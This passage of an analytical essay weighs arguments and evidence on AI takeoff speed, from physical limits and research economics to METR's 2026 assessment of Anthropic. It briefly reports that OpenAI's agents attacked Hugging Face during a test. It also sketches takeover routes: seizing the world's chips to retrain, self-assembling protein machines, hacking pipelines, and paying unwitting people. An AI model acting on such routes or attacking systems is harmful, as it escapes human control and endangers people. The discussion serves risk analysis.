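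His forecast is gradual in that the transformation takes years, but he counts those years from when AI is already smarter than Nobel Prize winners. He wrote in a footnote that such AI would probably help to build still better AI and "continue to get smarter quickly". The limits he describes apply mostly to what AI can achieve outside computing.

### How many bits a synapse erases

In their debate, Hotz and Yudkowsky also argued about whether physics limits intelligence itself. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature to energy. At room temperature the minimum is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, which would be enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at that minimum.

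Yudkowsky said the brain was about a million times less efficient than this limit, while Hotz thought it might already be at it. The brain's efficiency relative to the limit depends on how many operations it performs and how many bits each one has to erase. Hotz's blog post the next day implied about 2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second per person. Jacob Cannell, an engineer who has studied neuroscience and AI hardware, gave a lower figure in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023). He counted only signals crossing synapses, the connections between neurons, and assumed they had 10 watts of power.

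| Estimate | Operations a second | Power | Erasures that the energy for one operation would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotz | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 20 watts | 350,000 |
| Cannell | 10¹⁴ | 10 watts | 35 million |
| Cannell, if the brain were a million times as efficient | 10¹⁴ | 0.00001 watts | 35 |

Hotz's figures don't support his argument. If the brain were at the Landauer limit, each operation would have to erase 350,000 bits, but a circuit that multiplies two 8-bit numbers needs only a few hundred logic gates. By his figures, each operation in the brain uses hundreds of thousands of times the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, which is close to what Yudkowsky claimed.

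Cannell's objection to Yudkowsky is better. He argued that a millionfold improvement would leave too little energy for a synapse, which must at least read a stored value, do some arithmetic and write a new value. Landauer's minimum also assumes a very unreliable device, since heat would make a switch held in place by only that much energy fail about half the time. The energy available for a whole operation in Cannell's improved brain would make a single switch extremely reliable, but a synapse needs many switches.

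A conventional computer almost certainly can't do the brain's work for a millionth of the energy, though it might still use much less than the brain does. If one synaptic operation took a thousand reliable steps, the brain would be using about 600 times the energy it needed. Moving signals along nerves or wires also takes energy, which could account for much of the difference. Computers that never erase anything could in theory avoid Landauer's limit, but Cannell expected them to be enormous, slow or easily disrupted by errors. He thought that if Yudkowsky meant only those machines, the two of them essentially agreed about the brain.

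Even if the brain were perfectly efficient, that would not set a limit on AI, because a data centre can use far more power than the brain's 20 watts. Cannell estimated that a high-end chip does about 10¹⁵ simple calculations a second and that a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁶. At 700 watts a chip, a gigawatt would power 1.4 million chips, enough to match about 140,000 brains. Chips are much worse at fetching data from memory, and by that measure they would match only about 14,000 brains. In either case, the AI systems could think day and night and share everything they learned.

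Cannell's argument matters more for takeoff speed. Leahy imagined a hard takeoff coming from an algorithm that let a mobile phone run a human-level mind. A phone uses less power than a brain and gets much less computing out of each watt, so this would require software vastly better than the brain's. Cannell thought this unlikely, because evolution had searched for good designs for hundreds of millions of years and AI researchers had arrived at similar ones. He conceded that he had found possible gains of perhaps a few factors of ten "here or there". Gains of that size would take decades off Hotz's forecast.

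Cannell also calculated how quickly an AI could retrain itself if it seized every high-end chip in the world. He put the total at fewer than a million chips in 2023, which together could do about 6 × 10²⁶ calculations in a week. He estimated that training a human-level AI takes between 10²⁴ and 10²⁶ calculations, and assumed that each further level takes ten times as many as the one before. At the high estimate, the AI would not complete one further level in a week. At the low estimate he allowed perhaps three, although by his own numbers the third would take until about the thirteenth day. Companies have bought many more chips since 2023, which weakens this part of his case.

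Some people who replied to Cannell questioned whether efficiency matters so much. One pointed out that Einstein was far more productive than the average person, though his brain was no bigger. Cannell answered that fame exaggerates differences in ability, and that of the 100 billion people who have ever lived, nobody seems to have been ten times as able as John von Neumann. Another thought that his argument would also have ruled out humans becoming so much more capable than other animals. Cannell had attributed that change to language and culture, which let people pass on what they learn, and he thought it could happen only once. But AI systems can copy everything one of them has learned to all the others, which human culture can't do, so he may have been too quick to rule out a second such change.

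One commenter rejected the idea of a takeoff within days but expected AI to become about a hundred times better over six to twelve months. Cannell's arguments from physics give little reason to rule that out.

### Nanobots, proteins and bacteria

Yudkowsky's best-known response to the argument that building factories would slow a takeoff is that a superintelligent AI wouldn't need them. It might have proteins delivered to someone it pays to mix them in a beaker, where they would assemble themselves into a microscopic factory that could build more advanced machines. This would avoid years of industrial production.

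In his debate with Yudkowsky, Hotz said that designing such machines was an extremely hard search problem, but he gave little reason beyond the fact that people can't do it. His better point was that AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from experimental data instead of deriving the answers from physics. Yudkowsky replied that it needed no new experiments. Both were right, because AlphaFold's developers could start with the enormous collection of protein shapes that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years. An AI designing diamond nanobots would have no comparable collection, which supports Verdon's point about the need for data.

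In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky asked why an AI that could design proteins to order would still depend on the human economy. Scientists have since become quite good at designing proteins, and David Baker received half of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design. They have not produced self-replicating machines, which suggests that many difficult steps remain. This is weaker evidence about a superintelligence, which might get through those steps much faster.

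Hotz also called self-replication a pipe dream, and Yudkowsky replied that some bacteria can divide every 20 minutes. Bacteria show that matter can copy itself quickly without factories. Cannell accepts this but thinks cells are already about as good as such machines can be, so any practical nanotechnology would resemble biology. That limit is only partly reassuring, because it does not rule out a new disease. Hotz observed that Covid had not killed everyone, and Yudkowsky agreed that a virus would have difficulty killing every person, but an AI could do enormous harm without killing everyone.

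### Decades to change a factory

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, put more weight on institutions than on physics. In their 2025 paper *AI as Normal Technology*, they argued that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve rapidly. Factory owners took decades to benefit fully from electricity because they had to redesign their buildings and retrain their workers.

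Narayanan and Kapoor divide the process into four stages: researchers develop a new ability, companies build products with it, people start using the products, and organisations and laws adapt. In slides also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan noted that in 2024 about 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Use has grown since. Prospect reports two of their other examples. AI tools for predicting sepsis often failed in real hospitals, and self-driving cars took longer than expected because unusual situations kept arising on the road.

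Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) and explain why they say so little about recursive self-improvement. They think an AI can't remove bottlenecks outside itself by improving its own design. They also think benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, so "we don't have to fret as much about the speed of capability development".

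This is a good argument about the economy but a weaker one about risk. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any release. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that giving an agent internet access is a kind of deployment. But if deployment includes laboratory tests, it can happen as fast as development, and the decades that hospitals and factories take to adopt AI offer no protection.

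Slow adoption might also slow the development of AI. The subtitle of *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on their paper, is "What if AGI Can't Be Developed in an Ivory Tower?" If developers can only build human-level AI by learning from its use in real workplaces, slow adoption limits its abilities as well as its effects. If they can train it on problems that a computer can check, its abilities might improve quickly while the economy hardly changes. World output, which Christiano's test relies on, would then give little sign of that progress until quite late.

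*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replied that AI could be unlike any earlier technology even without a fast takeoff. Electricity changed society slowly, but it can't pursue goals or disobey instructions. If AI systems can, people could lose control even during a slow transformation, as Christiano feared.

### What an AI could do without a body

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei considers AI's lack of a body the best counterargument to his fear that it could take over the world, but he doesn't find it convincing. He imagines a country of 50 million geniuses that thinks ten times as fast as we do. It could take control of existing robots, such as self-driving cars, or help to build new ones. It might not need robots, because people already do much work for others they have never met.

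In 2021 a ransomware attack by criminals led Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, to shut its pipeline for several days. The attackers worked remotely and needed no factory. An AI able to break into many such systems at once could do damage without waiting for anyone to build anything.

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. Even if they are right, an AI may not need this ability, because it could pay people to do ordinary jobs whose purpose they don't understand.

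Physical limits still offer some protection against human extinction. Data centres depend on people for electricity, repairs and new chips. An AI that killed everyone before it had enough robots to replace them would soon stop working. It might wait or try to control people instead, and a takeover that kept people working could be just as hard to reverse.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that their economic and safety arguments are largely separate. Their economic case rests on slow adoption. Their safety case is mainly that people can control AI without making its goals match ours, and that controlling it isn't particularly hard. They therefore favour resilience, meaning institutions should prepare to absorb and recover from harms they can't predict. Amodei also expects physical bottlenecks, but he wants some binding rules now and stronger ones if the evidence of danger grows, largely because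 he thinks AI systems are unpredictable and hard to control.

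## Whether AI can speed up its own research: the models and the measurements

Physical delays slow AI research less than most other work because so much of it takes place on computers. Forecasters use the term software intelligence explosion for AI progress that accelerates through better algorithms alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports a survey in which 23 of 25 AI experts said that automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Whether this happens depends on how quickly research gets harder as AI improves and how far researchers can get without more chips.

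### Better researchers against harder problems

The usual model describes AI software by one number, S, the amount of useful AI work people can get from a given amount of computing. Better algorithms have already raised S a great deal. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

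In the model, the software level S grows at a percentage rate proportional to R^λ × S^(−β), where R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, doubling effort doubles the rate of progress, but λ is smaller when researchers partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find as software improves.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire them and buy chips. If AI does all of it, better software lets the same chips run more researchers, so R grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ − β), which rises with every improvement if λ is larger than β. Economists usually write this condition as r = λ/β > 1. (This r is not the exponent in dA/dt = kA^r, which here equals 1 + λ − β, but both exceed 1 in the same cases.)

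Each doubling of S takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table assumes that λ is 1 and that the first doubling after automation takes a year.

| | β = 0.7, so r is about 1.4 | β = 1.25, so r is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling compared with the last | 0.81 times as long | 1.19 times as long |
| Time for the tenth doubling | 8 weeks | 4.8 years |
| Time for all ten | 4.7 years | 24.6 years |

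An r below 1 doesn't guarantee a gradual takeoff, because automation may cause a large initial jump in research effort. Suppose software used to double once a year, and AI multiplies research effort by ten when it takes over from people. Even if r is only 0.8, the first doubling takes about five weeks and the first five take about nine months. Each doubling takes a little longer than the last, and the pace falls back to one doubling a year only after about 13 doublings, when software is about 10,000 times better.

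### Estimates on both sides of 1

If software and research effort both grow steadily, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, or the number of times software doubles whenever effort doubles. Economists can estimate r from past progress. In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI estimated it for several kinds of software, including computer vision (interpreting images), at about 1.4, and the chess program Stockfish, at about 0.8. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the evidence as imperfect and mixed.

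Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concluded in March 2025 that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. That August, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how large the effect might be in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considering the initial jump, the value of r, and how far software is from its physical limits. Their median for r was 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If λ is 1, each doubling takes almost three times as long as the last when r is 0.4, and about 0.6 times as long when r is 3.6. They gave about a 60% chance that an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

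Figures for language models are no more decisive. Cunningham and colleagues collected estimates that leading companies' staff grew by a factor of two to three each year and their chips by a factor of about 3.3. If salaries are a third of research costs and computing is the rest, research effort roughly tripled each year. Comparing that growth with estimates of software progress gives a rough value of r.

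| What the estimate covers | Improvement in software per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| First stage of training, for the largest models | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| First stage of training, earlier estimate | 3 times | 1.0 |
| All stages of training | 3.5 times | 1.1 |
| All stages, estimate from 2026 | 10 times | 2.1 |

Whether the implied r is above or below 1 depends on which estimate is used. The calculation also counts chips as part of research effort, and better software can supply more researchers but not more chips. So even an r above 1 may not be enough if research depends heavily on experiments, which need chips.

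### Researchers without enough chips

AI researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing. A company with a million automated researchers but no spare chips might be unable to test their ideas. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input, such as researchers, can replace another, such as computing. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since extra left shoes are useless without right ones, while two brands of petrol have a very high elasticity.

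The next table shows how much research output rises if the number of researchers grows while computing stays the same. It assumes that researchers and computing matter equally at the start.

| Elasticity of substitution | 10 times as many researchers | 1,000 times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times the output | 330 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
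| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. In the first version of their model, this implies an elasticity of 2.58, which would mean that researchers and computing replace each other easily and that an explosion is possible if r is above 1.

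Their other version counts experiments instead of raw computing. To learn whether a method works on the largest models, researchers may need to test it at nearly that size. Those models have grown so fast that each experiment has become more expensive relative to researchers' pay, yet companies have still devoted a larger share of their spending to computing. This suggests they couldn't do without the experiments, and the estimate of σ falls to about zero. An explosion would then require β to be negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu think this fairly implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then cause an explosion without any AI.

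The two versions support opposite conclusions, and the data aren't enough to show which is right. There are only 27 observations. Whitfill and Wu also had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it fixes the number of large experiments each company could run. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and training computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The exact share wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

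Better algorithms also reduce the compute an experiment needs, but they may not relieve the shortage, because they let companies train stronger models on the same chips. If experiments have to grow with those models, they will need as much compute as before. An AI that could predict the results of large experiments from small ones would help more. Human researchers already do this to some extent, and whether AI will do it much better is one of the main uncertainties about takeoff speed.

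The loop could also stall because AI improves only part of the process, and the part it can't improve limits the total gain, just as unavoidable waiting does in a biology project. Cunningham and colleagues call the temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where it can check results easily, so it might improve quickly at programming and mathematics but much more slowly at other work. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* similarly argues that AI can create training data for mathematics by writing millions of problems and keeping those whose answers it can verify, but can't produce reliable practice for every job that way.

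The 2026 paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two ways software improves. Greater efficiency lets a chip do more of the research that AI can already do, and greater capability reduces the share of research that only people can do. The human share is the only bottleneck the paper addresses, since it leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

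### Rapid automation without a software explosion

Erdil and Besiroglu, who helped produce the early estimates of r, are accelerationists in practice. In 2025 they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work in the economy. Yet they doubt that better software alone will cause an explosion. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in April 2025, they compared the idea to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion". Engines were important, but so were changes in farming, transport, trade and law. Erdil thought AI able to do any remote job was still about twenty years away.

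They argue that software and hardware have improved together because companies used each new generation of chips to find better algorithms. If that is why algorithms improved, a million automated researchers with the same chips would soon run out of useful experiments to run. Cunningham and colleagues also count this historical link as evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration. But the number of researchers grew over the same years, so the history can't show how much of the progress came from chips and how much from people.

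Erdil and Besiroglu do expect very fast economic growth eventually, once AI and robots do most kinds of work and companies reinvest the profits in more chips, power plants and factories. This is also a feedback loop, but a slower one, because factories take time to build. Their forecast is gradual in that change spreads through the whole economy before any AI becomes overwhelmingly powerful.

Their policy of hastening automation does not depend much on this forecast. In an essay later in 2025, they and Matthew Barnett, another founder of Mechanize, argued that full automation is inevitable because somebody will build whatever is useful enough. The only real choice, they wrote, is whether to hasten it or leave it to others. This argument would apply equally to a sudden takeoff. But the forecast does affect how dangerous the policy is, since hastening automation is much riskier if software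 can improve itself without more chips.

### What the companies report

In 2026, AI companies began publishing figures on how much AI contributes to their research. Most are the companies' own estimates, which outsiders can't fully check.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Output of Anthropic staff using Claude Mythos Preview, March | 4 times as high | 130 employees, median of their own estimates |
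| Code merged per Anthropic contributor, April to June, against 2021 to 2024 | 8 times as much | Anthropic |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research that Claude "leads", August | 26%, up from under 1% in February | Anthropic, using its own models as judges |
| Length of research task that OpenAI's models complete alone 80% of the time, January to July | About 15 minutes | OpenAI |
| Output of Anthropic staff using its best internal model, October | 12 times as high | Employees, in informal polls |
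| Anthropic's pace of progress in October, against March 2024 to October 2025 | About 2 times as fast | METR, from Anthropic's internal data |

The figures for code are the weakest evidence of faster research. The Decoder reported that Anthropic itself said the eightfold increase in code output almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that if researchers once spent half their time on code and have to do a fixed amount of other work for every line, even instant programming could only double their output of code. An eightfold increase would therefore mean that the other work became faster too, or that much of the extra code is worth less than the old.

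In Anthropic's 26% figure, "leads" describes work that Claude does under human supervision. The company found no cases in which AI completed research tasks entirely on its own. In September Anthropic reported that it had not seen a sustained doubling of its pace of progress. That is compatible with the 26% figure, because AI can do a larger share of the work without making the whole process twice as fast.

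OpenAI said in the same month that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It defined this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people set the priorities. More than half of the successful runs on tasks of four to eight hours needed a person to intervene. A system that needs this much help can speed up research, but it can't carry out the whole research process by itself.

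Cunningham and colleagues used company reports to study whether AI's speedup of its own research could sustain itself. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests. In their model, progress keeps accelerating without extra people or chips if each additional point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that the gain since the first coding agents has been about 9% per point. Over ten points, a 15% gain per point makes researchers four times as productive, compared with 2.4 times at 9%.

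They called this a back-of-the-envelope calculation and noted that the gain per point had been rising, so the loop might soon become strong enough. The feedback was already at about 60% of the required strength, and the remaining gap is not large given how uncertain the figures are.

Faster progress doesn't by itself prove that the loop has crossed that line. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) defines a reproduction number for AI research, much like Yudkowsky's k. The number is above 1 if one improvement leads to more than enough further improvement to offset the growing difficulty of research. A company could cross this threshold before anyone noticed an acceleration, or progress very quickly while still below it, for instance by buying many more chips.

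### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence so far appeared on 5 November 2026, after METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its researchers. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

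In the spring, Benjamin Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, partly because Claude Mythos might owe its abilities to an unusually large training run. That doubt was reasonable at the time, but evidence from newer, unreleased models weakened the training-run explanation.

The result is still uncertain. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, on which progress was 1.9 times as fast as before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure was 1.4 when every developer's models were included. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the period METR used for comparison.

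Readers can't examine much of the reasoning either. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended this in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details would give other developers a roadmap for going faster. He may be right, but the redactions keep the evidence from people trying to settle the dispute about takeoff speed.

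Access did lead METR to correct one of Anthropic's public claims. In a public document in August, the company had said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was much less sure of this in the private version, where one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In a separate review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

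On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI doubling the pace of progress. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this conclusion on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold.

### Why doubling the pace takes so much

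*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that researchers must be working far more than twice as fast. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. AI improves through both better algorithms and more computing, so if only the algorithms speed up, they have to improve two to three times as fast to double overall progress. Cotra assumes that researchers and experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, with an elasticity of 1, so researchers' output has to rise by the square of that speedup, or four to nine times. After allowing for ideas getting harder to find, she estimates about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic's staff reported.

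Cotra wrote that if the acceleration feeds on itself, a simple extrapolation points to superintelligence within a year. Only a few months earlier, staff had reported a gain about half as large with Claude Mythos 5. METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks serious enough to stop progress in the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in that finding.

Gradualists can also draw an argument from her calculation. If making researchers ten times as fast only doubles the pace of progress, doubling it again might require another tenfold gain, or more if ideas keep getting harder to find. The agreement with the staff polls is also weaker confirmation than it seems, because METR considered those polls very weak evidence.

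### Naam's objection

In September, two months before METR's assessment, the futurist and science-fiction writer Ramez Naam, who is usually optimistic about technology, argued in detail against an imminent explosion. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. Figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply that it needed to be only about 1.7 times stronger.

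Naam thought benchmarks exaggerated what AI could do in a laboratory. Extrapolating from the Epoch index, he expected OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take a person four hours. On OpenAI's own research tasks, the equivalent length in July was about 15 minutes. He admitted the tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. But AI would have to reliably complete many such tasks in a row before it could replace researchers.

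He also argued that research has diminishing returns and that each step forward needs much more money and computing. According to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas similarly found that progress had accelerated but that each unit of it cost more than the last.

Naam's point that there was no sign yet of an acceleration is out of date since METR's assessment, at least for Anthropic. The assessment doesn't refute his point about benchmarks, because METR's main measure is itself built from them. Patel replies that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems within about three years. In both fields, AI can check many of its results and practise thousands of times. This argument is persuasive for making a program run faster, but less so for deciding which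 new design will still work in a model a hundred times larger, because the only sure test is to train a model that large.

### Forecasts and policies after November

Davidson's policy view follows closely from his model. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he said that it is "most important to go slowly and cautiously" when the most extreme risks emerge, and that a large acceleration would therefore be a change for the worse. If he became convinced that r was well below 1 and the initial jump was small, he would lose much of this reason for caution.

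Noah Smith, the economist who published Naam's essay on his blog Noahpinion, says he is agnostic about an intelligence explosion and thinks the question matters little for policy. If an explosion is possible, he argues, halving the pace of progress would only delay it by a few years, and nobody could arrange a complete halt. He underestimates how much a few years might help researchers trying to make AI safe, but his policy views clearly don't depend on takeoff speed.

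Christiano responded very differently. Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that after METR's assessment, Christiano predicted very rapid progress, with a possible AI takeover within six to 12 months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. The gradual takeoff he described in 2018 also began with AI doubling the speed of research, so his new forecast departs less from his old model than it sounds. He already saw merit in a global pause in 2023, but he now wanted one urgently.

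## David Sacks's claim that the rapid-takeoff forecast failed: the evidence since 2022

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "Doomer narratives were wrong" and that events had refuted the forecast of a sudden takeoff. ("Doomer" is a mocking name for someone who thinks AI will probably end in catastrophe.) He wrote this fifteen months before METR reported an acceleration at Anthropic. Few people with power over AI policy have argued so directly from takeoff speed.

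### What Sacks wrote

Sacks made the claim in a post on 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarised the post, and Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reproduced it in full. He said the doomers had assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would improve itself, leave its rivals far behind and soon become a godlike superintelligence. Instead, he wrote, the leading models had similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability, and companies kept overtaking one another, "which shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". He added that models were developing different strengths, such as coding or mathematics, rather than one becoming best at everything.

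He called this a Goldilocks situation. Five American companies were competing at the frontier, and open-source models offered 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. Like Verdon, he thought the most likely bad outcome was an alliance of corporate and state power, which competition makes harder to form. He also wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, but added that "the AI race is highly dynamic so this could change."

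The economist Tyler Cowen, who co-writes Marginal Revolution, agreed with him. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme forecasts, both utopian and destructive. Sacks made a similar point on All-In, the podcast he co-hosts. All-In Predictions (2025), a site that tracks forecasts from the show, quotes him as saying "we're not in like a loop of recursive self-improvement". The site treats this as a forecast up to at least 2028, although the quotation gives no date.

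Sacks's leapfrogging argument correctly shows that no company had gone through a rapid takeoff by August 2025, because the others could not have kept overtaking a company that had. But this refutes only people who expected a takeoff by then, and the best-known forecasters didn't. *AI 2027*, published four months earlier, placed its takeoff in 2027. Yudkowsky had given Hanson no date, and Christiano had never thought a sudden takeoff was the more likely outcome.

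### "Not yet" and "disproven"

In *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) compared the White House's position to telling someone in 1911 that their 1906 warning of a great-power war had been a fever dream. He also compared it to hearing in November 2019 that Covid is coming, then calling it a false alarm in February because nobody you know has caught it.

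Mowshowitz was mostly answering Sacks's colleague Sriram Krishnan, who had written that the notion of imminent AGI was "now effectively proven wrong". Krishnan's claim was about timelines, while Sacks's was about takeoff. GPT-5 might have been some evidence on timelines if it had fallen far short of expectations, but Mowshowitz argued that it was on trend. It looked disappointing partly because OpenAI and its competitors had released so many models since GPT-4 that each step seemed small. OpenAI had made only one intermediate release between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and had faced little outside competition.

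The 1911 comparison is a reason not to call the forecast "disproven", but the same reasoning would protect any warning without a date. Someone who warned of war in 1906 should have been able to say what they expected to see by 1911, such as larger armies or sharper crises, and what would have made them less worried. People who warn of a sudden takeoff should be able to do the same.

Transformer's *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences* was more concerned with the political effects. It blamed OpenAI for giving the GPT-5 name to a modest release, arguing that this helped spread the idea that an AI slowdown was inevitable. That idea, it argued, would make preparing for transformative AI seem less urgent. It cited Sacks's post as an early example. Mowshowitz also quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks people argue too much about moderate differences in timelines.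 Like Sacks, Greenblatt focuses on takeoff speed, which he considers much more important for making the case that AI is risky.

Sacks left his post as AI adviser in May 2026 and now co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology. That September he told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic" and that the risks could be managed. He sounded more worried in a post quoted in Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a partisan article friendly to him. He said his biggest worry was a company training a superintelligence to see itself as a new species, free to reject human instructions, which he called "a recipe for Frankenstein".

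In 2025 Sacks reassured readers that AI set no goals of its own, but by late 2026 he feared that a company would build an AI that did. Neither statement mentions takeoff or withdraws his claim that the rapid-takeoff forecast failed. He blames the danger on how one company trains its models, so by his account another developer could avoid it however fast AI advances.

### What each side should have expected

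Almost everyone in the dispute agrees that progress could become very fast if AI takes over its own research. The evidence since 2022 comes from before that point, so it can only help decide between the two sides where they made different predictions about the period leading up to it.

| Subject | Gradual view | Sudden view | Record to late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad measures of ability | Rise along a trend | Could rise steadily, stall or leap | Steady rise, faster since 2024 |
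| Income from AI | Enormous before the most powerful systems arrive | Could stay small | Over $100 billion a year |
| Gaps between developers | Small | Small until one AI begins to improve itself | Small among released models |
| What progress needs | Many small improvements and more chips | A few deep insights | Mostly small improvements and more chips |
| AI's help with AI research | Modest at first, then growing | Little until a threshold | Pace roughly doubled at one company |

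The gradual view matches the record in every row. The sudden view clearly conflicts with it only on what progress requires, because elsewhere it was compatible with several outcomes. Much of the dispute between the two sides is over how much credit the gradual view deserves for its more precise predictions.

### Capability since GPT-4

GPT-4 scored about 126 on the Epoch Capabilities Index when OpenAI released it in March 2023. OpenAI's o1 reached 142 in December 2024, GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026. Epoch found that the best score has risen by around 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Sacks was therefore right that GPT-5 was not a leap.

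But the trend it followed was already much steeper than the old one. If 15 points a year is 90% faster than before, the earlier rate was about eight. Extending that earlier line from GPT-4 would have predicted about 153 by September 2026, which is too low by more than a year and a half of progress at the old rate. Progress has been smooth since 2024, but the change of pace that year was a departure from the earlier trend.

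METR's time horizons also rose without an obvious break. The time horizon used here is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes half the time. METR estimated it at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, about three and a half hours for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR later changed its method, which lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%, but under either method the horizon doubled about every five months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. Over the whole period since 2019, it had doubled about every seven months.

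Epoch's index rises roughly in a straight line while METR's time horizon grows exponentially, though both measure the same models. "Steady" progress therefore means equal gains each year on Epoch's index but a constant doubling time on METR's measure.

METR's figures are also unreliable for the most capable models, where they would matter most. METR estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything beyond 16 hours. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would have reached about 64 hours by November, but METR's tasks could not have distinguished that from a jump to 640 hours. The lack of a visible jump in METR's figures since the spring is therefore almost no evidence that none occurred.

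### Abrupt tests inside a smooth average

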